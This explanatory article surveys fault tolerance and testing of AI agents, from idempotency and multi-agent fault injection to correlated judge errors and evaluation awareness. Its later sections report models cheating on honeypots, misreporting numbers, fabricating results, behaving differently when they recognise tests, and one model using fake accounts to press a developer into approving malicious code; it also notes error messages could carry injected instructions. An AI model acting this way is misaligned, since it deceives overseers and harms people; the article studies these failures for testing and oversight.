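Idempotency keys prevent duplicates, but they don't show whether the first attempt worked. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separated the two problems by testing the software that carries out an agent's actions. Xu recorded 96 model replies in 24 invented cases, then replayed them while crashing the software at chosen points, so no models ran during the trials. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the simpler versions of the software repeated an action 117 times. The full version repeated no actions. It gave each action a fixed identity, which the receiving service checked.

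Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the software checks after a crash which actions the service has carried out. The software still repeated no actions, but in all 100 trials in which the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. If the action were paying an invoice, the customer would not pay twice, but someone would still have to find out whether the invoice had been paid.

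In a follow-up with lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the service rejected the second request because it accepts the action only from a particular state, as when a case moves from one status to the next. Designers can sometimes build actions this way to avoid the problem without a key.

Because of its protection, the full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, and when Xu prevented it from saving its records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The study ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but these reuse the same 24 cases, so they are better evidence of how consistently this software behaves than of how other software would behave.

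A job can go wrong even when every tool works. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with €1,500 for a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time to save time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. An agent could avoid this if it knew beforehand which bookings it could hold or cancel. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Many have labels that indicate, for example, whether a call is safe to repeat. These labels are only rough hints, and the standard ones cannot fully express any of the guarantees that would prevent such mistakes.

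### How the form of an error changes the response

The right response to an error depends on its cause. An agent should usually retry when a connection drops, correct its request when the error message identifies a mistake, and stop when it is denied permission. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights and found that a model's choice of response also depends on where the error appears in the conversation.

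An error normally appears in the tool's reply. In a first study of six models, five retried the call in at most 37% of cases when a temporary error appeared this way. When the researchers instead deleted the failed call and described the error in a note in the user's part of the conversation, the same five almost always retried after temporary errors and corrected fixable ones. Adding a sentence of advice, such as saying that a retry should work, also helped most models. But the advice names the right action, so the results with advice partly measure how well models follow instructions.

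The note had a side effect on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which kept calling the tool after errors that no retry could fix. An explicit order not to call any tool again failed in all 60 cases. When the researchers put the note in a new user message after the failed exchange, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, stopped correctly 95% of the time with the ordinary error, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept and the note in a new message. Keeping the call and putting the note in a new message made little difference for most other models.

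Woo and colleagues then built the improved form into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. On the explicit errors in ToolMaze, it raised success by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. They also tested a coding agent that was denied access to its data source. With the improved form, the agent reported the denial in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent wrote a file of results in 5 of 12 runs, which it must have made up.

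*Outcome Monitors* (2026) applies a similar idea to plausible wrong data. A program checks the tool's result and attaches a note naming any expected property that is missing. This gives the agent something like the error message it would otherwise not get. According to Woo and colleagues, the notes raised the success rate on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

Both methods depend on recognising the fault. Woo and colleagues' rules gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and the wrong advice for 4%, and agents did considerably better when the researchers supplied the exact kind of fault. Wrong advice can be worse than none, because an agent whose payment has already gone through may well pay again if told that a retry should work. Woo and colleagues would therefore restrict that advice to calls that are safe to repeat. Moving an error into the user's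 part of the conversation also gives a tool's text more authority, which an attacker could exploit by hiding instructions in an error message.

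## How do faults spread between cooperating AI agents?

When agents build on one another's output, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment with a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

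Part of a message can also get lost on the way. Ordinary programs mostly exchange messages in a fixed format. If a booking program requires a price limit and a request arrives without one, the program rejects it and somebody sees an error, although the loss of an optional field can go unnoticed. Agents mostly write to each other in plain language, where almost every sentence is optional. For example, a planning agent might write, "Book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights. Keep it under €150 a night. It must have free cancellation." If the last sentence goes missing, the rest still looks like a complete instruction, so the receiving agent books a cheap non-refundable room and reports success.

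### A verifier that accepts incomplete evidence

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied faults like this in more than 29,000 runs. The 100 tasks included shopping online, answering questions from a Reddit-style forum and repairing software. The agents were built on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two smaller Qwen models.

The agents worked in three arrangements. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor both instructs the worker and checks its evidence. The flat arrangement is the sequential one plus a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent.

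A fault injector between the agents could interfere with the request that tells the worker what to do, the observation that a tool or website returns, or the handoff of evidence at the end. One of the six faults in the main experiment was a lost request. In the other five, the evidence was lost, late, out of date, altered or incomplete at the handoff.

In one forum task, the worker gathered its evidence and sent it to the verifier, but the injector removed three required fields from the message. The message was still valid, so the software delivered it as usual. The verifier accepted it when it should have rejected it. The system recorded no sign of a problem and didn't try to recover, and the run failed.

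The final answer in that run was correct, but Zhou and colleagues still counted the run as a failure because success on tasks like this also required the right evidence. This strict oracle is sensible for testing a verifier, since a verifier that accepts a right answer without evidence may well accept a wrong one too. But it also means that some runs counted as failures in the study would have satisfied a user.

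### Loud and silent failures

The injector applied 15,882 faults, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Some of the tasks would have failed anyway. Among tasks that the same agents completed without a fault, the sequential and hierarchical arrangements still failed about 97% of the time, and the flat arrangement failed between 37% and 62% of the time, depending on the model.

Zhou and colleagues had complete records of the system's reaction to 8,335 of the failures. Of these, 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble.

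| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Incomplete evidence | 76.2% |
| Altered evidence | 26.3% |
| Out-of-date evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

The software detects a missing message because an agent is left waiting for it, but when only part of a message is missing, the next agent continues working with what it received.

The most harmful fault varied with the task. In the flat arrangement, altered evidence ruined 99.6% of the shopping runs but only 3.1% of the software repairs. Incomplete evidence ruined 53% of the shopping runs and every software repair, because the repair tasks needed explicit evidence for the final decision. So a team that tests its agents on one kind of task learns little about which faults will harm them on another.

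These figures measure the harm a fault does once it has happened, not how often faults happen. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network itself in 3,600 runs. Delays and losses reached the agents mostly as late messages and timeouts, and 36% of the runs showed none of the effects the researchers tracked. Corrupting the network's data packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message. Incomplete or altered evidence is therefore more likely to come from the software that stores, shortens and forwards messages than from a bad connection.

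### Why a second route rescued so many runs

Under faults, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of its runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The direct line from the worker to the deciding agent explains nearly all of the difference. It carried a copy of the worker's evidence that the injector had not touched, so the deciding agent could still do its job when the copy sent through the verifier disappeared. The direct line raised the success rate for lost-evidence faults by about 66 percentage points. When the fault came before the worker had any evidence to send, the flat arrangement had almost no advantage.

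Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handoff, the only step that the direct line bypasses. The 53% therefore depends heavily on the choice of faults. If the experiment had included only lost requests, the three arrangements would have appeared about equally fragile.

Agents can also recover lost information by coming across it again. Zhou and colleagues studied tasks in which agents browse from table to table on a shop's administration pages. They examined 110 sequential or hierarchical runs in which an observation went missing. In 82 of these, the agent later received another table, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the evidence went missing at the handoff instead, after browsing had ended, all 110 runs failed.

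In the 1,408 cases that every combination of arrangement and model faced, switching to the flat arrangement fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures, while switching the model fixed between 0.2% and 4.5%. A better model still cannot read a message that never arrived. None of the three models was among the strongest available, though, and a stronger one might more often notice that evidence was missing, but it would still need a way to ask for it.

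Among runs with complete records, the second route cut the share that failed from 94.6% to 32.1%, but the share that failed silently fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. About half of the remaining failures were therefore silent.

It can also hide a fault from the people running the test. In a smaller experiment with the flat arrangement, every run succeeded despite the injected faults, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted bad evidence. Engineers who looked only at the results would never have learned that the check did not work. Avižienis and colleagues warned about this drawback of masking.

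Zhou and colleagues then tried two kinds of protection on 106 failures. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates fixed 67.9% of them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again if something was missing fixed the other 32.1%. Resending does not help with corrupted evidence because the new copy is corrupted too, so the agent has to go back to the source. But when the same fault affected every route, including the one for the new evidence, none of the 18 runs recovered in either arrangement tested.

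### Damaging the model's reply

A message can also be faulty before an agent sends it, if the reply from the agent's model is cut short or never arrives. A tool called AgentChaos injects faults at this point by intercepting the web traffic between the agents and the company that runs the model. Gou Tan and colleagues presented it in a paper for the 2026 ASE software engineering conference.

The six basic faults are a server error, a timeout, and a reply that is empty, cut to 30% of its length, full of garbled characters, or in the wrong format. Each fault can affect either the text of the reply or a tool call, and can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls at random, or on the first three calls. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Another 17 combine several faults or inject a fault at a chosen position.

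The table shows how many percentage points four multi-agent systems lost on a set of programming problems, averaged over the faults.

| System | How its agents work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
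| EvoMAC | Repeated revision | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder lost the most with every model, but the order of the other systems changed. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. The figures therefore don't support the claim on the project's website that the systems rank in the same order whichever model they use. They do show that a pipeline, in which each agent builds on the one before, is far more fragile than arrangements in which agents go back over each other's work.

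The largest losses were all in the pipeline. A single early fault lowered its performance by up to 84 points, and a combination of faults by up to 86. The project's AgentChaos package page lists a maximum loss of 62 points for a fault on every call. A fault on every call should be at least as damaging as one early fault, so the 62 is presumably an average over several types of fault.

A reply cut to 30% of its length did the most damage, because the next agent took it for a complete one. Server errors and timeouts look more severe but did less harm, because they are obvious and the systems usually tried again. Garbled characters are also hard to notice, but they caused a drop of less than 7 points, perhaps because a model can often still read the text around them, whereas it cannot recover the missing 70% of a plan.

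### Faulty instructions, extra messages and delays

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 types of fault on three other systems and found, by contrast, that faults in message delivery were the least harmful. Despite these faults, MetaGPT, a software-writing pipeline, still solved more than 93% of the tasks it could solve without faults.

The two results are compatible because the studies injected different faults. Jia and colleagues repeated messages, returned them to their senders or sent copies to agents that did not need them, without changing their content. MetaGPT's fixed rules for discarding duplicate and irrelevant messages handled every case. Zhou and colleagues removed information, which no filter can restore. The 93% figure also comes from MetaGPT alone, because the other two systems had no messaging component in which to inject such faults.

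The most damaging fault in *MAS-FIRE* was "blind trust", in which the researchers instructed one agent to accept everything another agent told it, then put errors in the other agent's messages. MetaGPT and a two-agent system called Camel solved none of their tasks under this fault. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables, has a judge that can send an answer back for correction. With DeepSeek-V3, it still solved 71% of the tasks it had solved without the fault, but with GPT-5, the stronger model, it solved only 6% of them. GPT-5 obeyed the instruction and stopped checking, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway.

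This does not make the weaker model the safer choice, because a judge that ignores a bad instruction by accident may also ignore a good one. GPT-5 did better on other faults. For example, it kept 45% of its successes when the researchers planted false statements in MetaGPT's messages, while DeepSeek-V3 kept 23%. The main lesson of the bad-instruction result is that instructions in these systems are a single point of failure for every check that depends on them.

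A delayed message could hold up everything after it, even if its content is intact. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a system in which agents design, write and test software together. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs produced most of that average. Some of the increase may not come from the delay, because the same task can take a different number of steps each time. In a simple system with two agents, the same delay added about 1.3 seconds.

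### Finding the fault afterwards

When a run fails, engineers can look through its trace, the record of every model call, tool call and message. The traces of multi-agent systems are very long, so engineers may want a language model to read them instead. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used AgentChaosBench, a separate project from AgentChaos, to test how well this works.

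The researchers ran five applications, including one that writes books and one that assesses job candidates, on five inputs each, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, which gave 5 × 5 × 11 = 275 traces. The faults included broken and slow tools, altered tool output, tasks sent to the wrong agent, and a bypassed guardrail (a check that let through a request it should have blocked). They then removed all signs of the injection and asked five models what had gone wrong and where.

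The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, the right component in 31%, and both in 22%. Random guessing among the ten faults and "no fault" would pick the right fault about 9% of the time. The tests did not include the leading American models, which would probably score higher.

The average combines very different results for different types of fault. DeepSeek-v4-pro listed the correct fault among its top three suspects in 24 of 25 cases for a broken tool, 23 for a timeout between agents, 4 for altered tool output, and 1 for a bypassed guardrail. Models usually classed runs with a bypassed guardrail as normal, because the trace contained an ordinary "pass" and nothing to show that the request should have been refused.

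AgentChaos also found that existing methods identified the type of fault less than 53% of the time, and only 4.3% for truncated replies, the most harmful type. Developers tended to blame the model for being too weak.

People who search traces for errors and timeouts will therefore find the faults that are easy to find anyway. A model's verdict that a run looks normal is weak evidence that the run had no fault, even though DeepSeek-v4-pro correctly cleared 22 of the 25 fault-free runs. Asking the model more than once is also worthwhile. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test, its first choice changed in nearly half of the cases, although its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

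Comparing a faulty run's trace with one from a normal run on the same input makes some faults easier to spot. With a normal trace, Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, did 55 points better at spotting that a huge reply had filled the agent's memory and 35 points better at spotting a slow tool. It did not get better at finding altered output or bypassed guardrails. A normal trace can't reveal a bypassed guardrail when the request is harmless, because a working guardrail would also allow the request and the traces would look the same. Somebody has to check the decision against the policy itself.

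Better records would make other faults easier to see. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can store a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each message at both ends. If the hashes differ, something changed the message on the way, and nobody has to judge whether it reads well. This would catch the missing sentence about free cancellation, but not a reply that was already cut short when the agent sent it on.

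Long traces are also a practical problem. Half of those in AgentChaosBench had more than about 108,000 tokens, and the longest had 638,000. Zhang and colleagues reduced each step to one line giving the step's name, duration, output size and a short preview. DeepSeek-v4-pro did about as well with these summaries as with the full traces, at roughly a ninth of the cost.

### Copies of a model share its mistakes

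Another common protection is to give several agents the same question and take a vote. Suppose that three agents each get 10% of their answers wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

*3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%*

If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also wrong 10% of the time, so the two extra agents are useless. If half of each agent's errors have a cause that affects all three at once and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) also points out that the program that counts the votes can fail, and adding agents doesn't prevent this.

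Three copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to be near the bad end of this range. Different models do better, but they still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. This agreement was more common between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. It was also more common between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend for more accurate models.

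Models can be expected to share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people as well. But shared errors weaken a vote whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting offered no way to tell which model was right.

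Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.391, which makes the panel worth

*9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes*

With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 / 0.391). On 5.1% of the items, all nine judges were wrong. A judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, though whether that is an error is debatable when the sentence is ambiguous.

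Pairwise correlations can still understate the risk that all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All of them failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations predicted 2.3%. Because of these shared failures, no vote among the models could score above 94.8%. A few of the 17 problems may have a wrong answer in the key, which would make every model look wrong. Using models from different companies helped only a little. In a group of 15 models, the correlation on mixed questions was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies. On harder questions, it was 0.40 within a company and 0.38 between companies.

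*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three versions of a program, all written by AI agents, cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Disagreement over whether voting helps is partly about what to compare the vote with. A vote often fails to beat the best member of the group, but it tends to beat the average member, which is useful when nobody knows which member is best.

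The same problem affects agents that check each other's work. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that wrote and reviewed code over several rounds. The groups reduced security flaws by up to half overall, but some kinds became more common in the code that the reviewers approved, because the writer kept making the same mistakes and the reviewers grew more confident. Different models shared many of these blind spots.

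A check can fail even when neither agent makes a mistake in its own work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) considers an agent that misreads a specification, writes a program from that misreading and then writes tests that the program passes. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent works from the original specification and not from the first agent's code or notes. In the hotel example, a verifier that received the planner's message without its last sentence would confirm that the booking was correct, whichever company had made the verifier's model.

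## Can experiments on models and agents be measured and repeated?

Netflix's chaos experiments depended on three conditions that its engineers could mostly take for granted, but each can fail to hold for an AI agent. The engineers could tell whether viewers were getting what they wanted by counting video starts. Two groups of servers running the same software behaved almost identically until one received a fault. And a server doesn't recognise an experiment and change its behaviour in response.

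### Checking what the agent did

If a video fails to start, the viewer's device reports it within seconds. But an agent can answer every request quickly and without errors while booking the wrong flights, and customers may not find out until they get to the airport. A travel company could count how many bookings its customers cancel within a day, but that count comes late and many other things affect it. Testers therefore usually need an oracle to check each run separately.

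The most dependable oracle is a program that inspects the final state, as Gupta's ReliabilityBench does for flight bookings. But the program checks only what its author thought to include. An agent that booked the right flight and then a second one by mistake would still pass the program's check for a confirmed reservation. A stricter program could compare the whole database with the expected result, but it might fail an agent for adding a harmless note to the customer's file.

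Someone also has to write the conditions for every task, and some tasks, such as explaining a contract, leave no final state to inspect. Even when the database is correct, the agent may have told the user something false. In Li's tests, agents usually reported success after causing a duplicate.

### Comparing runs that should agree

Metamorphic testing works even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the result, then runs the system on both inputs and checks whether the change had that effect.

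Suppose a tester gives an agent the same task in two separate runs, worded differently. The first request is "Book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 15 January." The second is "Bob is going to a wedding in Paris. Find him the lowest fare from London on 15 January and book it." Both runs should end with the same reservation. If they don't, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which flight was cheapest. The tester can also change the list of flights and predict the effect. Adding a cheaper flight should make the agent switch to it, and adding a more expensive one should change nothing.

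Gupta traces the method to earlier software testing, including DeepTest and DeepXplore, two tools for self-driving systems that rotate, blur or brighten camera images. A slightly brighter picture of the same road should not change how the car steers. For agents, the changes include synonyms, reordered conditions, irrelevant details and corrections halfway through. Gupta compares only the final states, because an agent may reasonably take different steps to the same result.

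Some of these pairs are not fully equivalent. One replaces the date 15 January 2024 with "tomorrow", which is the same request only if the agent knows that today is 14 January. If it doesn't, a mismatch in the results shows a fault in the test.

The method suits fault injection because a run with a brief timeout should end in the same state as a run without one. But two runs can end the same way and both be wrong. If the flight search always leaves out the cheapest flight, every version of Bob's request will end with the same expensive booking. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, since two clean runs in Kraishan's experiment matched only 63.3% of the time.

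### Language models as judges

Neither method can easily show whether an agent noticed that a figure looked suspicious. For questions like this, researchers often ask another language model, called a judge, to read the run and decide. Kraishan's judge agreed with a human on 86% of a sample, and all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. These rates apply to those judges and questions, so a team that gives a judge a new task has to compare its answers with people's again.

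Judges are least useful for rare behaviour. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain cheating, and a judge catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 18 real cases and 49 honest runs, so nearly three quarters of its flags will be false.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a monitor to look for models cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds, which is sensible, though the estimate of missed cases can only cover kinds of cheating that people had spotted.

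People who check a grader's verdicts can also be wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) described skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. From what the model had written, the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Any person or model that judges a run by the agent's account of it can make this mistake.

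### Why the same fault leads to different actions

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random, favouring the likely ones. After a timeout, an agent might write "I'll try again" in one run and "I'll check whether that went through" in the next, and its later steps depend on which it wrote. Longer jobs are less likely to repeat exactly. If an agent has a 5% chance at each step of departing from its previous path, it will repeat a 20-step path only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

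Always picking the most likely token doesn't remove all the variation in a model's output. Servers process many users' requests together, and how they group the requests can slightly change how numbers round, which occasionally puts a different token first. Live tools and websites also change between runs.

Woo and colleagues cite a measurement on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used software repair test, in which the success rate for single attempts varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. If a developer changed an agent's instructions and saw a three-point gain, the gain could easily be due to chance.

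The averages can also hide how inconsistent an agent is on individual tasks. In Gupta's travel tasks without injected faults, agents succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but succeeded twice in a row only 75% of the time. A quarter of the pairs of runs contained a failure and an eighth of all runs failed, which implies that each of those pairs had exactly one failure and no agent failed the same task twice under the same conditions. The results for customer support and online shopping show the same pattern. The models are old and the groups were small, but running each task only once would have missed about half of the unreliable ones.

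### How many runs an experiment needs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 97% of runs normally and in 90% when a certain tool is slow. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of runs needed in each group is roughly

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.97 − 0.90)² ≈ 190*

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the two success rates vary by chance. The last bracket is the gap between those rates. It is squared, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

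| Success without the fault | Success with the fault | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 95% | about 1,500 |
| 97% | 90% | about 190 |
| 97% | 80% | about 50 |
| 97% | 50% | about 10 |

AgentCheck gave each agent ten scenarios for each fault, which is enough to reveal a collapse but not a moderate decline. The runs should also cover many different tasks, because 190 runs of the same booking only show how the agent handles that booking.

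An experiment needs many more runs if its judge is unreliable. If a judge is wrong 14% of the time, equally often about successes and failures, true success rates of 97% and 90% will appear as 83.8% and 78.8%. The gap shrinks from seven points to five and chance variation grows, so each group needs about 930 runs. A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the averages, but this doesn't restore the lost precision.

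Pairing the runs reduces the number. Each faulted run gets a clean twin on the same task, identical up to the moment of the fault. Some tasks are so hard that the agent fails with or without the fault, and these no longer blur the comparison because both twins fail. In the best case, the fault sometimes breaks a run that would have succeeded and never rescues one that would have failed. The twins then differ in only 7% of pairs, and the number of pairs needed is about

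*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 − 0.07²) / 0.07² ≈ 104*

That is 208 runs instead of 380. The saving shrinks as chance makes more twins differ, and it disappears if twins are no more alike than two unrelated runs.

Woo and colleagues made their paired runs as alike as possible by using an inference engine that always produces the same tokens from the same input. They gave a model the same conversation up to a failed tool call and varied only how the error reached it, so any change in its next action came from that variation. However, their main comparisons did not test the random choice of tokens that agents normally use. An exact rerun follows only one of the paths an agent might have taken, and repeating it gives the same result every time.

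### What a model update does to old results

Netflix's experimental results went out of date as engineers changed the services. An agent's behaviour can change much more abruptly when its owner replaces the model.

peralice had recently written that models often don't stop cheating even when they are obviously in a test. Four days later there was an exception. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut, and put one extra line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With Fable 5.1, the line made little difference. The model took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. With Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. This was a couple of days' work on one very obvious honeypot, and peralice called it tentative, but a fall that large is unlikely to be chance.

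A team can stay on a fixed version of a model while the provider offers it, then repeat a standard set of experiments before switching to a new one. Testing ten faults against one shared clean group, at 190 runs each, would take 2,090 runs for every update, so small teams will probably look only for large changes.

Updating a model can also make an existing test less reliable. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Gonzales, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, so a new model may recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to the previous one. If the new model scores better on an old test, it may have improved or simply recognised the test.

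### Models that recognise a test

A language model can recognise from a test's content that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. According to Gonzales's summary, OpenAI's list of giveaways includes inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response.

Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness from a model's internal activity. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools to read that activity during each test conversation, and a judge model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the conversations reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little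 or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse. The 43% figure also depends on the judge model's error rate.

Reading what a model writes is a poor substitute for such tools. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites UK AISI tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a model that could identify a test may not be considering whether it is in one while it works. Even so, a tester who searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested would have found very few.

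The institute has since become more worried about this kind of evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Such monitors often read a model's written reasoning, which testers also check for signs that the model has recognised a test.

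Evaluation awareness appears in Chinese models as well as American ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research had found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What recognising a test does to behaviour

In the best comparison so far, models behaved worse in tests than in real use, contrary to the obvious worry that a model will behave well during a test and worse afterwards. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Gonzales, all six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

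Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling them the correct objective improved the results substantially, and telling them a wrong one made the results substantially worse. The gap was widest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the objective. A model might, for example, mistake a warning for an obstacle it is supposed to get past, and so fail a test of caution because it thinks the test measures persistence. Some of the gap could come from differences between the tasks, because a test built around a warning may be harder than ordinary programming.

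This may also explain why one line had such an effect on Fable 5.2. In that line, peralice told the model that it was being tested and that the test measured its behaviour, which is close to stating the objective. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that this would cause a change. But peralice tested different models on a different task, so this is a guess.

Good benchmark results may also be misleading. Fable 5.2's cheating rate averaged about 10% on peralice's own benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a honeypot. Overall, peralice tentatively thought that Fable 5.2 exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If so, the benchmark had mostly measured how well the models recognised honeypots.

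A model can also mistake real events for a test. In a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In those cases, the belief that the targets were simulated looks more like an excuse for the attack than its cause.

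Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for a serious act such as an attack on a stranger, but less clearly so for estimating how often a model ignores a warning, because OpenAI's tests made that look more common than it was. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

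### Why honesty doesn't solve the problem

None of this requires a model to hide anything. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 5% of runs when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't, and says so to anyone who asks. If it suspects a test in 80% of the test runs, the testers will measure

*0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%*

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real jobs, the rate in use will be

*0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%*

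Extra runs only make the testers more certain of the 10%. The 3/*n* rule for clean runs has the same weakness, because it applies only to the test's conditions, which include the model's suspicion. The testers could try to count only the runs in which the model suspected nothing, but they would need a way to identify them. Those runs may also be the ones with the mildest temptations.

### Realistic tests, real use and ordinary breakdowns

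One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI builds some simulations from real, anonymised conversations, which removes the artificial requests. But a program still has to imitate the tools' replies, and Gonzales reported OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in them can be enough for a model to notice that it is being tested. Keeping the replies consistent is difficult because, for example, if an agent creates a file, a later listing of the folder has to include it with a plausible size and time.

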